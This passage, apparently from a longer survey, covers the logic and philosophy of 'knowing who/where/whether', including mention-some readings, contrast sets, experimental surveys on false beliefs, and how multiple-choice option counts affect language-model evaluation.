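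Xiang, in *Complete and true*, accepts that purposes matter but doubts that they are the whole explanation. Suppose a dean wants to meet three people who could chair a committee. If purposes alone fixed the reading, "John knows who can chair the committee" should be able to mean that he knows of three such people. Xiang judges that it can mean only that he knows of one or that he knows of all of them. Xiang concludes that grammar helps determine which readings are available, and in particular that "can" makes the mention-some reading possible. "Who came to the party?", which lacks "can", normally asks for everyone who came.

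The two readings coincide when there is exactly one correct answer, as there is for the value of a quantity. A four-digit PIN, for example, has 10,000 possible values. Anyone who knows that it is 4071 also knows that it is not any of the other 9,999. Conversely, anyone who knows, for every number, whether it is the PIN also knows what the PIN is. Knowing whether the PIN is one particular number is much easier. A thief who has tried 1234 and failed knows whether the PIN is 1234, but still has 9,999 possibilities left.

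Partly for practical reasons, some logicians treat "knows the value of c" as a single operator instead of building it from "there is" and "knows that". If a language lets quantifiers such as "there is" combine freely with K, often no mechanical procedure can decide for every formula whether it is consistent. Wang combines "there is an x such that" and "the agent knows that" into one operator that cannot be split. He proves that such a procedure then exists for models in general if the language cannot state that two things are identical, but that the full logic is still undecidable for the partition models used here.

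### Knowing who

Hintikka wrote "the agent knows who b is" as ∃x K(b = x), and contrasted it with K∃x(b = x), which means only that the agent knows b is somebody. If b is the open valve, the controller on amber satisfies only the second formula. Similarly, suppose either Ann or Ben wrote an anonymous pamphlet, and a reader has no evidence which of them did. The reader knows that somebody wrote it, but there is no particular person whom the reader knows to have written it.

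Now suppose the reader answers "Who wrote it?" with "The author wrote it." The reader knows that this is true. However, "the author" refers to Ann in the state where Ann wrote the pamphlet and to Ben in the state where Ben did. The sentence is true in both states, so someone can know it without being able to tell the states apart.

In his earlier survey, Wang gives a similar example, in which someone asks who gave the first speech and is told "the first speaker". He explains that Hintikka added the conclusiveness condition to deal with such answers. Under this condition, knowing that a did something amounts to knowing who did it only if one also knows who a is. Formally, K(a wrote it) does not entail ∃x K(x wrote it).

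An answer can also be informative and still fail this condition. Learning that the writer of the preface also wrote the rest of the pamphlet rules out states in which different people wrote the two parts. But it does not help the reader decide between Ann and Ben unless the reader knows which of them wrote the preface. Wang notes that it is debatable whether every context imposes the condition. An editor who only wants to know whether to pay one contributor or two may be satisfied with the answer about the preface.

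The condition raises the problem of what counts as knowing who someone is. Hintikka distinguished two ways of identifying the same person across possible states. The first uses the person's position in the agent's field of view, so a guest at a party can say who Bill is by pointing at him. The second uses public facts, so a guest can know who Bill is by knowing that he is the mayor. A guest may be able to do either without the other.

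A card game shows how this affects what the agent has to tell apart. An ace and a king lie face down, one on the left and one on the right, and one of them is the winning card. There are four states, since the ace may be on either side and either card may win. "Which card wins?" divides these states in two different ways:

- By rank, one cell contains the two states in which the ace wins, and the other contains the two in which the king wins.
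- By position, one cell contains the two states in which the left-hand card wins, and the other contains the two in which the right-hand card wins.

A player who has learned only that the ace wins knows the answer by rank but not by position. A player who has learned only that the left-hand card wins is in the opposite situation. Both have the same amount of information, since each can exclude two of the four states. Whether a player knows which card wins therefore depends on how the questioner identifies the cards. A player who has to pick up the winning card needs to know its position. Testers face a related choice when they decide whether differently worded answers from a language model count as the same answer.

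Sometimes the right answer is a rule rather than an individual. Hintikka's example is knowing whom every young mother should trust, where the intended answer is "her own mother". Someone can know this without knowing any of the mothers' names. Here the x in "there is an x" ranges over functions that assign a person to each young mother, and the conclusiveness condition requires the agent to know which function it is. Hintikka thought that much scientific knowledge had this form, since experiments often aim to discover how one quantity depends on another.

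### False answers alongside true ones

So far, whether an agent knows where, which or who has depended only on which answers it knows to be true. George (2013), in *Knowing-'wh', Mention-Some Readings, and Non-Reducibility*, argues that this is a mistake. In a version of his example with the three newspaper shops, Janna knows that Newstopia sells Italian newspapers and has no beliefs about the other shops. Rupert also knows that Newstopia sells them, but he falsely believes that Paperworld does too. Both know the same single correct answer, yet George judges that Janna knows where one can buy an Italian newspaper and Rupert does not. If he is right, knowing where to buy a newspaper depends on more than which answers someone knows.

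One reason for the judgement is practical. If Rupert acts on his beliefs, he may go to Paperworld and come back without a newspaper. His knowledge about Newstopia does not prevent this, because he wrongly believes that Paperworld sells newspapers too, and so cannot tell the shop that sells them from the one that doesn't.

The partition models cannot represent Rupert's mistake, because the actual state always belongs to an agent's own cell, and in that state Paperworld does not sell newspapers. Yang (2023), in *Knowledge-wh and False Belief Sensitivity*, therefore uses a weaker logic, S4.2, and a definition on which an agent believes p if it does not know that it does not know p. In S5 this definition would make belief the same as knowledge, because an agent that does not know p always knows that it does not. Allowing false beliefs requires dropping that guarantee, as S4.2 does. Rupert does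 not know that Paperworld sells newspapers, since it doesn't, but he also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, so he counts as believing it.

With B for "the agent believes that", George's condition becomes

∃x Kφ(x) ∧ ∀x (Bφ(x) → φ(x)).

The agent must know at least one correct answer, and everything it believes to be an answer must be one. The same requirement can apply to complete answers. Suppose Ann and Bill passed an exam and Chris failed. *Embedded interrogatives* (Roelofsen, Theiler and Aloni, 2014) sets out what various readings of "John knows who passed" require.

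| Reading | About Ann and Bill | About Chris |
|---|---|---|
| Mention-some | John knows of at least one that he or she passed | no requirement |
| Mention-some, sensitive to false answers | John knows of at least one that he or she passed | John does not believe that Chris passed |
| Weakly exhaustive | John knows that both passed | no requirement |
| Intermediate | John knows that both passed | John does not believe that Chris passed |
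| Strongly exhaustive | John knows that both passed | John knows that Chris did not pass |

The strongly exhaustive reading, which is the partition account, requires John to tell the actual state from one in which Chris also passed. The intermediate reading doesn't require this, provided that John has no opinion about whether Chris passed. A person or machine can therefore meet the intermediate standard while leaving a wrong answer open.

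In the partition account, more information never stops an agent from knowing an answer. Roelofsen and colleagues instead require the agent to have enough information but not too much, meaning that its information must not support a false answer. They find no such upper limit for "is certain". For example, Rupert is certain where one can buy an Italian newspaper even though he is partly wrong.

George's argument depends on a judgement about two imaginary people that others may not share. In *Non-Reducibility with Knowledge wh*, Phillips and George (2016) tested this judgement on English speakers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In their story, Sue's friend Bob tells her where she can buy an Italian newspaper. Participants rated their agreement with "Sue knows where she can buy an Italian newspaper" from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).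 In the first experiment, 103 participants gave an average rating of 6.23 when all Sue's beliefs were true, and 4.88 when she was right about Newstopia but wrong about Paperworld.

A second experiment had 989 participants, used several forms of the sentence, and added a case in which Sue had only a false belief. Other participants rated the negative sentence, that Sue doesn't know where.

| Sue's beliefs | "Sue knows where" | "Sue doesn't know where" |
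|---|---|---|
| All true | 6.24 | 2.84 |
| One true, one false | 4.24 | 3.50 |
| All false | 1.97 | 5.66 |

These results support George's claim that false beliefs matter, but not his claim that a single one destroys knowledge. In the mixed case, the average for "knows" was slightly above the midpoint of 4, and the average for "doesn't know" was below it. These averages could mean that most participants were undecided, or that some firmly agreed and others firmly disagreed.

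Phillips and George tested whether participants marked Sue down because her information was less useful, rather than because she knew less. They changed the story so that Sue needs a newspaper and Bob has the beliefs about the shops. In one version they share no language, so Sue cannot learn anything from him. Participants rated the information that Bob knows where to buy a newspaper about equally useful whether his beliefs were all true (3.93) or mixed (3.46), and the difference was not statistically significant. Their agreement that Bob knows where Sue can buy one still fell, from 6.63 when his beliefs were all true to 5.21 when they were mixed. This is good evidence against the usefulness explanation, although, as Phillips and George acknowledge, it does not rule out every explanation based on conversational habits.

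Sue's false belief apparently did not make participants doubt that she knew about Newstopia. Their average agreement that she knew she could buy a newspaper there was 5.94 when all her beliefs were true and 5.64 when one was false, again not a significant difference. A sample of about 160 people could have missed a smaller effect, but the drop for "knows where" was much larger.

*Knowledge wh and False Beliefs* (Phillips and George, 2018) reports six experiments in which both the presence and the proportion of false beliefs affected the ratings. In one, Sue believed that all three shops sold Italian newspapers, and the number that did varied from none to three. Agreement fell with each additional false belief, and averaged 3.77, just below the midpoint, when two of the three beliefs were false. George's formula does not predict this, since it treats one false belief as no better than two.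 Phillips and George suggest replacing "everything the agent believes to be an answer is one" with a threshold, so that enough of these beliefs must be true and the context helps determine how many.

Rejecting a correct answer can matter, as can accepting a false one. Someone who knows that Newstopia sells Italian newspapers but wrongly believes that Cellulose City does not makes this mistake. Xiang reports experiments in which such false denials affected people's judgements. How much each kind of error mattered depended on whether the question called for one answer or for all of them.

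Other philosophers think the standard formula demands too much. In an example Yang adapts from this literature, Bob reads a book's instruction for changing a light bulb. The instruction is right, but only because of a rare printing error, and everything else in the book is wrong. Bob's true belief is too lucky to count as knowledge that this is how to change a bulb, but it still seems natural to say he knows how to change one. If so, a true belief about one method is sometimes enough for knowing how, and Bob need not be able to tell a reliable book from an unreliable one. Yang develops a separate logic for each of four accounts and does not choose between them. The accounts require either knowledge or true belief, with or without a ban on false answers.

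### Knowing how to tell things apart

An agent can know one doctor without being able to tell doctors from everyone else. Naumov and Tao's *An Egocentric Logic of Knowing How to Tell Them Apart* introduces an operator for the second ability. An agent can tell apart those who have a property if every individual either has it in all the states the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one or lacks it in all of them. Written with quantifiers, this is the mention-all formula again: for every x, the agent knows whether x has the property.

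The new logic lets the operator apply to what other agents know. It is "egocentric" because its formulas describe agents and not only states, so "is sick" can be true of one agent and false of another in the same state. Naumov and Tao use an example with three agents and four states.

| Agent | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Pairs of states the agent cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
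| First | sick | sick | sick | well | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 |
| Second | well | well | well | well | 1 and 4; 2 and 3 |
| Third | sick | sick | sick | sick | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 |

In state 1, the first agent can tell the sick from the well even though it cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2, because the same agents are sick in both. The second agent cannot tell the sick from the well in state 1, because it cannot exclude state 4, in which the first agent is well. In state 2 the second agent can, because the only other state it considers possible is state 3, where the same agents are sick. So an agent may have this ability in one state and lack it in another, even when its information partition stays the same.

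In state 3, the first agent does not know whether it is sick, so it cannot tell the sick from the well. But it can tell which agents know that they are sick, because in both state 3 and state 4 the third agent knows this about itself and the other two do not. An agent can therefore sort others correctly by what they know about a question that it cannot fully answer itself.

Some of the operator's properties resemble those of knowing whether. An agent that can tell the sick from the well can also tell the well from the sick. If it can also tell doctors from non-doctors, it can pick out the sick doctors. And if an agent is sick and can tell the sick from the well, it knows that it is sick, because it can settle its own case too.

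Despite its name, the operator describes information the agent already has, not a skill. A nurse with a thermometer could find out which patients have a fever, but by this definition she cannot tell them from the other patients until she has taken their temperatures. The definition also covers only the individuals in the model, so it leaves open whether the agent could classify a new patient correctly.

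## Thought experiments and surveys on which alternatives matter

A logic of knowledge gives results only after someone has chosen which states to include in the model. Philosophers have tried to guide that choice by describing imaginary cases and asking whether the person in each knows something.

Fred Dretske's "Epistemic Operators" (1970) describes a visitor to a zoo who sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". Most people would say the visitor knows they are zebras, even though the visitor hasn't checked whether they are mules painted to look like zebras. Dretske concluded that the visitor knows the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules. The partition model does not allow this, because in it anyone who knows something also knows whatever follows from it. On Dretske's account, knowing something requires ruling out only a limited range of relevant alternatives,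 and painted mules are ordinarily outside that range.

Alvin Goldman's "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge" (1976) describes a driver, Henry, who correctly identifies a barn by the road. Goldman then adds that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns to passing drivers. Henry happens to be looking at a real barn, and he sees it as clearly as before, but Goldman thinks he does not know that it is one. Façades in a distant country presumably would not have prevented him from knowing.

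In this section, discriminating two cases means responding differently to them. A barn and a façade probably produce slightly different images on Henry's retina, so his local state may differ between them, but he would call both barns. The contrast set is the set of wrong answers that someone has to discriminate from the true one in a given case. Henry's contrast set includes "It's a façade" because of his surroundings.

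### The television case

In *Knowing the Answer*, Schaffer (2007) argued that the contrast set depends on the question. Suppose that George W. Bush, then the US president, is speaking on television. Almost any viewer can tell him from the singer Janet Jackson, but few could tell him from the comedian Will Ferrell doing a good impression of him. Schaffer thinks an ordinary viewer may know whether Bush or Jackson is on television but not know whether Bush or Ferrell is.

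1. On the usual view, knowing the answer to a question is just knowing a certain proposition, the one that happens to be the true answer. At six o'clock, for example, knowing what time it is amounts to knowing that it is six.
2. "Is Bush or Jackson on television?" and "Is Bush or Ferrell on television?" have the same true answer, which is that Bush is on television. Schaffer calls such questions convergent.
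3. On the usual view, then, anyone who knows the answer to either question knows the answer to both.
4. But the viewer knows the answer to the question about Jackson and not to the one about Ferrell.
5. So the usual view is wrong. Knowledge of an answer relates a person, a proposition and a question, and the person must know the proposition as the true answer to that question.
6. "Know" means the same in "knows whether" and "knows that". English speakers can use it once for both, as in "I know what time it is, and that I promised to cook dinner". So knowing that something is so also involves a question, which the conversation usually supplies.

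Schaffer's other main example is a goldfinch in the garden. Three convergent questions about it call for different kinds of expertise.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is there a goldfinch in the garden, or a raven? | almost anyone with decent eyesight |
| Is there a goldfinch in the garden, or a canary? | perhaps only an expert birdwatcher |
| Is there a goldfinch in the garden, or at the neighbour's? | perhaps only the homeowner |

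Contrast sets cannot always be ranked from lenient to strict. The question about the neighbour's garden differs from the others because it requires knowing where the garden ends, which an expert on finches may not know.

Schaffer treats every question as multiple-choice. "Who is on television?" lists no options, but the conversation in which someone asks it supplies them. He compares this to an exam, where a teacher can make an easy question hard by changing only the wrong options, and a student may know the answer only when those options are easy to rule out. Dividing up the same wrong options differently doesn't change what the student must rule out. If Sam is five feet tall and the wrong options cover every height of six feet or more, the student must rule out all of those heights whether the exam splits them into two bands or three.

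The same analysis applies to "knows that". A man may know that he has hands rather than stumps, but not that he has hands rather than being a brain in a vat that hallucinates them. Likewise, Dretske's visitor would know that the animals are zebras rather than giraffes, but not that they are zebras rather than painted mules.

Schaffer expected some readers to deny that the viewer's two pieces of knowledge differ, and he answered with examples that use other verbs, such as "forget". Suppose he left his keys on the table. He could forget whether they are on the table or by the phone without forgetting whether they are on the table or in the fridge, because he still remembers that they are not in the fridge. The true answer to both questions is the same. Other readers might say that the sentence about Ferrell only suggests, rather than states, that the viewer needs evidence against Ferrell. Speakers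 can usually cancel a mere suggestion, but it sounds absurd to claim to know whether Bush or Ferrell is on television while admitting that one has no evidence that it isn't Ferrell.

### Three judgements about one sentence

Aloni and colleagues agree that the viewer, whom they call Bob, does not know whether Bush or Ferrell is on television. They find "Bob knows whether Bush or Jackson is on television" much less clear, and explain how competent speakers could judge it false, undefined or true.

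The claim that Bob knows whether Bush or Jackson is on television is false on the partition reading of "A or B", which they favour. That reading requires Bob to know whether Bush is on, and he doesn't, because he can't exclude Ferrell. He knows only that the person is not Jackson. They point out that this is no better reason to say he knows whether Bush or Jackson is on than to say he knows whether Ferrell or Jackson is.

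The sentence can seem undefined because its negation sounds wrong too. "Bob does not know whether Bush or Jackson is on television" suggests that he can't rule out either man, when he can see that it isn't Jackson. Aloni and colleagues propose that both sentences presuppose that Bob knows whether Bush is on if and only if he knows whether Jackson is. This presupposition is false, so on their account neither sentence is true or false. As evidence, they mention that some people, themselves included, accept "It is not true that Bob knows …" more readily than "Bob does not know …".

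To get the judgement "true", they restrict the states. Only those in which one of the people named in the question is on television now count. Write A(Q) for the set of these states. With P(w) and Q(w) as in the first section, and ∩ for the states that two sets have in common, Bob knows the answer when

P(w) ∩ A(Q) ⊆ Q(w).

| Question | States Bob cannot rule out | Those that remain after the restriction | Does he know the answer? |
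|---|---|---|---|
| Bush or Jackson? | Bush, Ferrell | Bush | yes |
| Bush or Ferrell? | Bush, Ferrell | Bush, Ferrell | no |

Here the wording of the question removes a state, just as welding the valve shut removes one from the valve model. If the restriction always applied, though, a speaker could comfortably say that Bob knows whether it is Bush or Jackson but does not know whether it is Bush or Ferrell. Aloni and colleagues hear that as nearly a contradiction, so they conclude that the restriction comes from the conversation and not from the meaning of "know".

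They also offer a different explanation, which depends on whether Bob is thinking of Ferrell and whether he may properly ignore him. In a live broadcast from the White House, an impersonator is far-fetched. But if the man on the screen is mocking the president's own policies, Bob would be naive to ignore that possibility. To know something, Bob must have it in mind, and it must hold in every state that he can't rule out and that he either considers or ought to consider.

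This gives four combinations, and Schaffer's pair of judgements is correct in only one of them, where Bob is watching the live broadcast and has not thought of Ferrell. There, Bob knows that Bush is on television, and he fails to know whether it is Bush or Ferrell only because he isn't thinking about Ferrell. In the other three combinations he knows neither answer. So the contrast can arise even if the knowledge relation doesn't include a question. The drawback is that Bob can lose his knowledge of who is on television just by thinking of Ferrell, though his ability to discriminate faces stays the same.

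### Where the critics block the argument

Aloni and Égré deny that the two questions have the same true answer in *Alternative questions and knowledge attributions* (2010). On the partition account, a complete answer also covers the other person named. "Bush and not Jackson" and "Bush and not Ferrell" are different propositions, and the usual view does not imply that anyone who knows one knows the other.

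Brogaard (2009), in *What Mary Did Yesterday*, first objects to how Schaffer states the usual view. Most of its defenders say that a person knows the answer to a question if they know some proposition that answers it. On this formulation, the two sentences about the viewer can differ in truth value. If Jackson were on television, a viewer could know whether Bush or Jackson was on, but the question of whether Bush or Ferrell was on would have no true answer to know. This does not help much with Schaffer's own case, in which Bush is on television.

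For that case, Brogaard argues that within any one context the viewer knows both answers or neither. Someone who knows that Bush is on television can infer that Bush or Ferrell is, and so, she claims, knows whether Bush or Ferrell is. This looks doubtful, since a viewer told only that one of the two would appear could also say that Bush or Ferrell is on television, without knowing which. But Brogaard could reach her conclusion another way, because a viewer who knows that the man is Bush, and that Bush is not Ferrell, can infer that the man isn't Ferrell. Schaffer replies that inferring the answer to one question from a known answer to another does not always give knowledge. He and Brogaard therefore disagree partly over the principle that people know what follows from what they know, which Dretske rejected in the zebra case.

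Brogaard thinks the difference seems real because mentioning an impersonator makes us apply a higher standard. By that standard, the viewer does not know that the man is Bush, and so does not know whether he is Bush or Jackson. By the lower standard, the viewer knows both.

Like Schaffer, Brogaard is dissatisfied with the usual view. Suppose John is upset because Mary left, and Alice knows that Mary left but believes John is upset because he failed logic. If "Mary left" answers the question "Why is John upset?", the usual view implies that Alice knows why he is upset. She doesn't, because she has not connected what she knows with the question. Schaffer's account handles this case well, but Brogaard argues that it does less well with questions that have several true answers, such as where one can buy an Italian newspaper, because it refers to "the" true answer.

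In *Knowledge-wh and the problem of convergent knowledge* (2009), Kallestrup defends the usual view by noting that a question can have more than one true answer. Two questions may therefore share one answer without sharing all of them, and a person could know an answer to one question that does not answer the other. He also raises what he calls a revenge problem for Schaffer's account, which gives different contrasts to some pairs of knowledge sentences that seem equivalent and so treats them as reporting different knowledge.

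Steglich-Petersen, in *Knowing the Answer to a Loaded Question*, accepts that the two questions have the same true answer but denies that Sally could know the answer to one and not the other. "Sally knows whether Bush or Jackson is on television" presupposes that she knows it is one of the two. People who assess this sentence tend to grant her that knowledge, but they grant her different knowledge when they assess the sentence about Ferrell. He tests this by holding her information fixed.

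Suppose a reliable producer tells Sally that either Bush or Jackson is about to appear, and she then glimpses a swaggering, grey-haired man. She can work out that he is Bush and therefore not Ferrell, so she also knows whether he is Bush or Ferrell, even though she couldn't tell those two apart by sight. Now suppose the producer instead tells her that it will be Bush or Ferrell. After the same glimpse, she doesn't know whether he is Bush or Ferrell. In Steglich-Petersen's view, she doesn't know whether he is Bush or Jackson either, since he may be Ferrell. On this view, the sentences "Sally knows whether he is Bush or Jackson" and "Sally knows whether he is Bush or Ferrell" are both true in the first case and both false in the second.

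Schaffer had already answered a related suggestion, that a question gives new evidence to the person who hears it. He pointed out that we ascribe knowledge to people miles away who have not heard the question. This reply does not refute Steglich-Petersen's explanation, because on his account the people assessing Sally supply the extra information, whether or not she has it.

Students taking a multiple-choice exam do receive such information. They normally know that one of the four options is right, so a student who can rule out three can find the answer without recognizing it. All these philosophers can agree that the television viewer can tell Bush from Jackson by sight, but not Bush from Ferrell, and that if she learned it was Bush or Jackson, she could say which. They disagree about whether this ability amounts to knowing the answer before she learns that it was one of those two.

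### The right answer sheet

In the television case, a person can recognize the true answer only when the alternatives are easy. In *Knowledge by Constraint*, Holguín (2021) describes someone who has the true answer but can't recognize it as true at all. Two students, Peggy and Pete, buy answer sheets from a teaching assistant, Roger, and memorize them. Just before the exam, Roger tells them that one of the sheets is for the wrong exam, but he doesn't know which. The sheets disagree on every question. The first question is when the Berlin Wall fell. Peggy's sheet has "b: 1989" and Pete's has "c: 1991", so Peggy's is the one for the right exam.

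Peggy could naturally say that she knows the answer to this question if her sheet is the good one. She could also say that one of the two students knows it. Once Roger finds out that Peggy's sheet is the good one, he could say that she knows the answer. If these sentences are literally true, knowledge requires much less than philosophers usually suppose. Peggy should give "b" a probability of no more than one half, so she doesn't believe it in any ordinary sense, and she would not be justified in believing it. With 1,000 students who each have a different sheet, only one of which is good, the probability falls to 0.001, and Holguín thinks the sentences sound just as natural.

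Holguín finds the same pattern outside exams, which counts against the idea that "know" in an exam simply means "can answer correctly". For example, a boss gives two employees different room numbers for a meeting and then admits that one number is wrong. Each employee can say, "If I got the right room number, then I know where to go." Holguín also argues that these speakers aren't just talking loosely, as people do when they say that everyone "knew" stress caused ulcers until doctors showed that it didn't. He explains the ulcer sentence by noting that we often describe the world as it looked to other people. He knows of no comparable explanation for Peggy, who is under no illusion about her sheet.

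He accepts that the judgements are fragile. Many people are less happy with "Peggy knows that the answer is b" than with "Peggy knows what the answer is", and asking whether she really knows tends to change their minds. He therefore concludes that "know" picks out different relations on different occasions. On his account, Peggy knows something if it holds in every state compatible with both her ordinary knowledge and the true answer to a yes-or-no question supplied by the context. Here the question is "Are Peggy's answers good?", and the true answer is yes. Peggy ordinarily knows that if her sheet is good, the answer is b, so b is correct in every state that remains.

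The context has to supply a question, not just the statement that her sheet is good. If it supplied only the statement, Peggy would be certain to count as knowing, and it would be false for her to say, "There's a 50% chance I know what the answer to the first question is." When it supplies a question, whether she knows depends on which answer to that question is true, and she gives each answer a 50% chance.

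Farkas (2016), in *Know-wh does not reduce to know that*, also separates having an answer from knowing a proposition, but her cases come from arguments that a person's mind can extend beyond the brain. In the best-known example, a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook he always carries. Unlike Peggy, he has no reason to suspect that his notes are wrong.

Holguín accepts the judgements about Peggy as a working assumption and does not claim to have proved them right. Even if they are right, this use of "know" is a poor guide to whether someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. Peggy cannot tell the good sheet from the bad one, and would have written "1991" just as readily if she had bought Pete's. If the partition model similarly left out every state in which "B" is wrong, the program that always prints "B" would count as knowing every answer it gets right. The exam mark would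 not distinguish Peggy from a student who had learned the history, but offering them a bet on the answer or showing each of them Pete's sheet would.

### What ordinary speakers accept

These arguments rely heavily on how sentences strike a few philosophers, and early surveys found that other people did not always share their reactions. Philosophers had expected people to stop saying "she knows" when the stakes were high or when somebody mentioned a way of being wrong. *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed* (Schaffer and Knobe, 2012) describes a test by May and three colleagues that used a story in which Hannah thinks her bank will be open on Saturday. Different versions raised or lowered the stakes, and some mentioned that banks change their hours. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), average agreement that Hannah knows the bank will be open ranged only from 4.60 to 5.33. Mentioning changed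 hours had no significant effect, and the stakes had a very small one.

Schaffer and Knobe thought contrasts might matter more. In their story, Peter breaks into a jewellery store, forces open the safe and steals the rubies inside. Mary, a detective, learns that there has been a theft, finds Peter's fingerprints on the safe and sees him on video forcing it open. This evidence identifies the thief but does not show what he took, and she has no other information. Participants rated a sentence about her knowledge on the same 7-point scale. In each study, half the conditions drew attention to who the thief was and the other half to what he stole, with different participants in each half.

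| How the study set the contrast | Who the thief was | What he stole |
|---|---|---|
| "Peter rather than anyone else" or "the rubies rather than anything else" | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| "Mary knows who stole the rubies" or "Mary knows what Peter stole" | 4.91 | 2.62 |
| "Mary now knows that Peter stole the rubies", after a question about the thief or the loot | 5.24 | 2.97 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The study with the preceding question is the most informative, because everyone rated the same sentence, written by a news reporter in the story, and only the question the reporter was trying to answer changed.

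By the strict criterion, Mary does not know that Peter stole the rubies in either condition, since she can't exclude his having stolen emeralds. When the question was who did it, participants on average leaned towards saying that she knew, apparently because they didn't consider the emeralds. Schaffer and Knobe take this to show that knowledge itself involves a contrast. Steglich-Petersen explains the sentences with "rather than", "who" and "what" differently. On his account, "Mary knows who stole the rubies" presupposes that she knows rubies are missing, so participants give her that information and then find her evidence sufficient. He acknowledges that his principle does not apply directly when the sentence stays the same. But "Who stole the rubies?" also presupposes that someone stole rubies, so participants may have credited Mary with the same information there, and the results fit either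 account.

Schaffer and Knobe suggest that people can also choose a contrast without being prompted. In a survey by Beebe and Buckwalter, a vice-president tells a company chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and adopts the programme. Participants were more willing to say he knew about the effect when it was harmful than when it was helpful. Schaffer and Knobe's tentative explanation is that a harmful programme makes people think of the chairman not adopting it, which he can easily rule out because he has just decided to adopt it. A helpful one may make them think of it failing to help, which he can rule out only by trusting his vice-president, though other explanations of the survey result are possible.

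In the surveys by Phillips and George, described in the previous section, false beliefs about other options also lowered people's ratings by degrees. Together, the surveys are good evidence that people's willingness to say someone "knows" depends on the question at issue and on what else that person believes. An unqualified claim that someone knows something can therefore mislead a listener who has other alternatives in mind.

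But such judgements cannot establish what anyone can discriminate. Mary had the same evidence in both columns of the table, and the average ratings still differed by 1.5 to 2.3 points. To find out whether a viewer can tell Bush from Ferrell, a tester has to show her both men. The ratings also don't settle which contrast set a tester should use. Most people may ignore painted mules when they talk about zoo visitors, but a zoo inspector looking for fraud should consider them.

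### Definitions of knowledge for language models

Specialists do not agree on how to use the word either. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues surveyed 105 people. About half considered themselves philosophers, just over a third computer scientists, and most of the rest neither. The survey covered five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, which they also adapted to language models.

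| Definition | What it requires of a knower | Version for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | a true belief within a consistent system that includes everything that follows from it | high confidence in the proposition and its consequences, and in nothing that conflicts with it |
| Justified true belief | a true belief and a justification for it | high confidence in a true proposition, and some interpretable rationale for it |
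| Knowledge as basic | knowledge itself, which has no simpler components | the proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | a true belief that comes from aiming at the truth | high confidence in a true proposition, caused only by truthfulness |
| Predictive accuracy | a belief that leads to correct and relevant predictions | probable knowledge of the proposition and its relevant consequences |

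In a survey by Fierro and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions of knowledge, and respondents disagreed about when a language model can be said to know something. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the disagreement about models comes from the different definitions. If so, two experts could agree on all of a model's test results and still disagree about whether it knows the answer.

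The definitions also differ in which alternatives a tester must consider. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a proposition if it gives the proposition high confidence relative to the other values it could take. For "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the alternatives are other cities. Whether the model counts as believing this can therefore depend on which cities the tester includes, much as the answer depends on Ferrell in the television case.

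Their definition of true belief requires far more, because the system must be confident in everything that follows from the proposition. This brings back the problem of logical omniscience, and no real system could fully meet the requirement. The definition by predictive accuracy covers only relevant consequences, but someone has to decide which ones are relevant. For example, when a model is edited to give a new team for the footballer Lionel Messi, some researchers also check whether it now gives the right league and country of residence. "Knowledge as basic" could require very little. On the extreme reading that Fierro and colleagues mention, a model is its own knowledge bank and so knows whatever it outputs, which erases the difference between asserting and knowing.

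Many computer scientists have used a simpler test, in which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro and colleagues object that this test does not check the related propositions that the true-belief and predictive-accuracy definitions require. It can also miss inconsistency, since a model might fill that blank with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg".

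## Tests that vary the options and the wording

A tester who asks a model to complete "The capital of Germany is __" has not specified which wrong answers the model must avoid. A multiple-choice test lists them, so whoever writes the options also chooses the contrast set. In this section, a system discriminates the right answer from a wrong one when it chooses the right one and not the other. It must also keep choosing the right answer when the tester shuffles the options, which the program that always prints "B" cannot do.

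### Guessing among the remaining options

If a system can rule out k wrong options out of n and guesses evenly among the rest, it is right with probability 1/(n − k).

| Wrong options ruled out | Chance of being right with four options | Chance of being right with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 14.3% |
| 8 | – | 50% |
| 9 | – | 100% |

A system that can rule out only the three wrong answers on the four-option test gets full marks on it, but on the ten-option test it must guess among seven options and is right about one time in seven. The four-option test treats every unlisted answer as impossible, much as leaving C out of the valve model did. Adding options makes the test harder only if the system cannot rule them out. A system that can exclude two of the original wrong options and all six new ones has a 50% chance on either test.

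A total score does not show how many options a system ruled out. On questions with four options, one system might always exclude two wrong ones and guess between the other two, while another might recognize the answer to a third of the questions and guess blindly on the rest. Both would average 50%. If six wrong options were added to each question and the first system could exclude none of them, its average would fall to 12.5%, while the second system's would fall only to 40%.

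MMLU-Pro, the best-known test to add more options, raised the number in 2024 to ten, from four in the older MMLU exam. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) used up to one hundred. Models had to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake in a list of Korean sentences. The same 30 faulty sentences were used at every list length, and each appeared in 1,000 random lists per length. The correct sentences came from either an easy pool or one covering the full range of difficulty.

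| Model | Easy pool, 4 options | Easy pool, 100 options | Full pool, 4 options | Full pool, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-preview | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

These falls are less severe than they look. A system that narrowed every list of 100 to seven sentences and then guessed would score about 14%, so EXAONE may still have been ruling out most of the wrong options. Scores should also fall somewhat because each question requires more comparisons. If Gemini's errors against different sentences were independent, its 98.8% with three wrong options would mean it handled each one correctly about 99.6% of the time. It would then score only 67% against 99 wrong options, and its actual score was higher. HyperCLOVAX, however, seems to have chosen partly by position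 rather than content. With 100 options from the full pool, it chose one of the first ten 53 percentage points more often than the mistake was among them.

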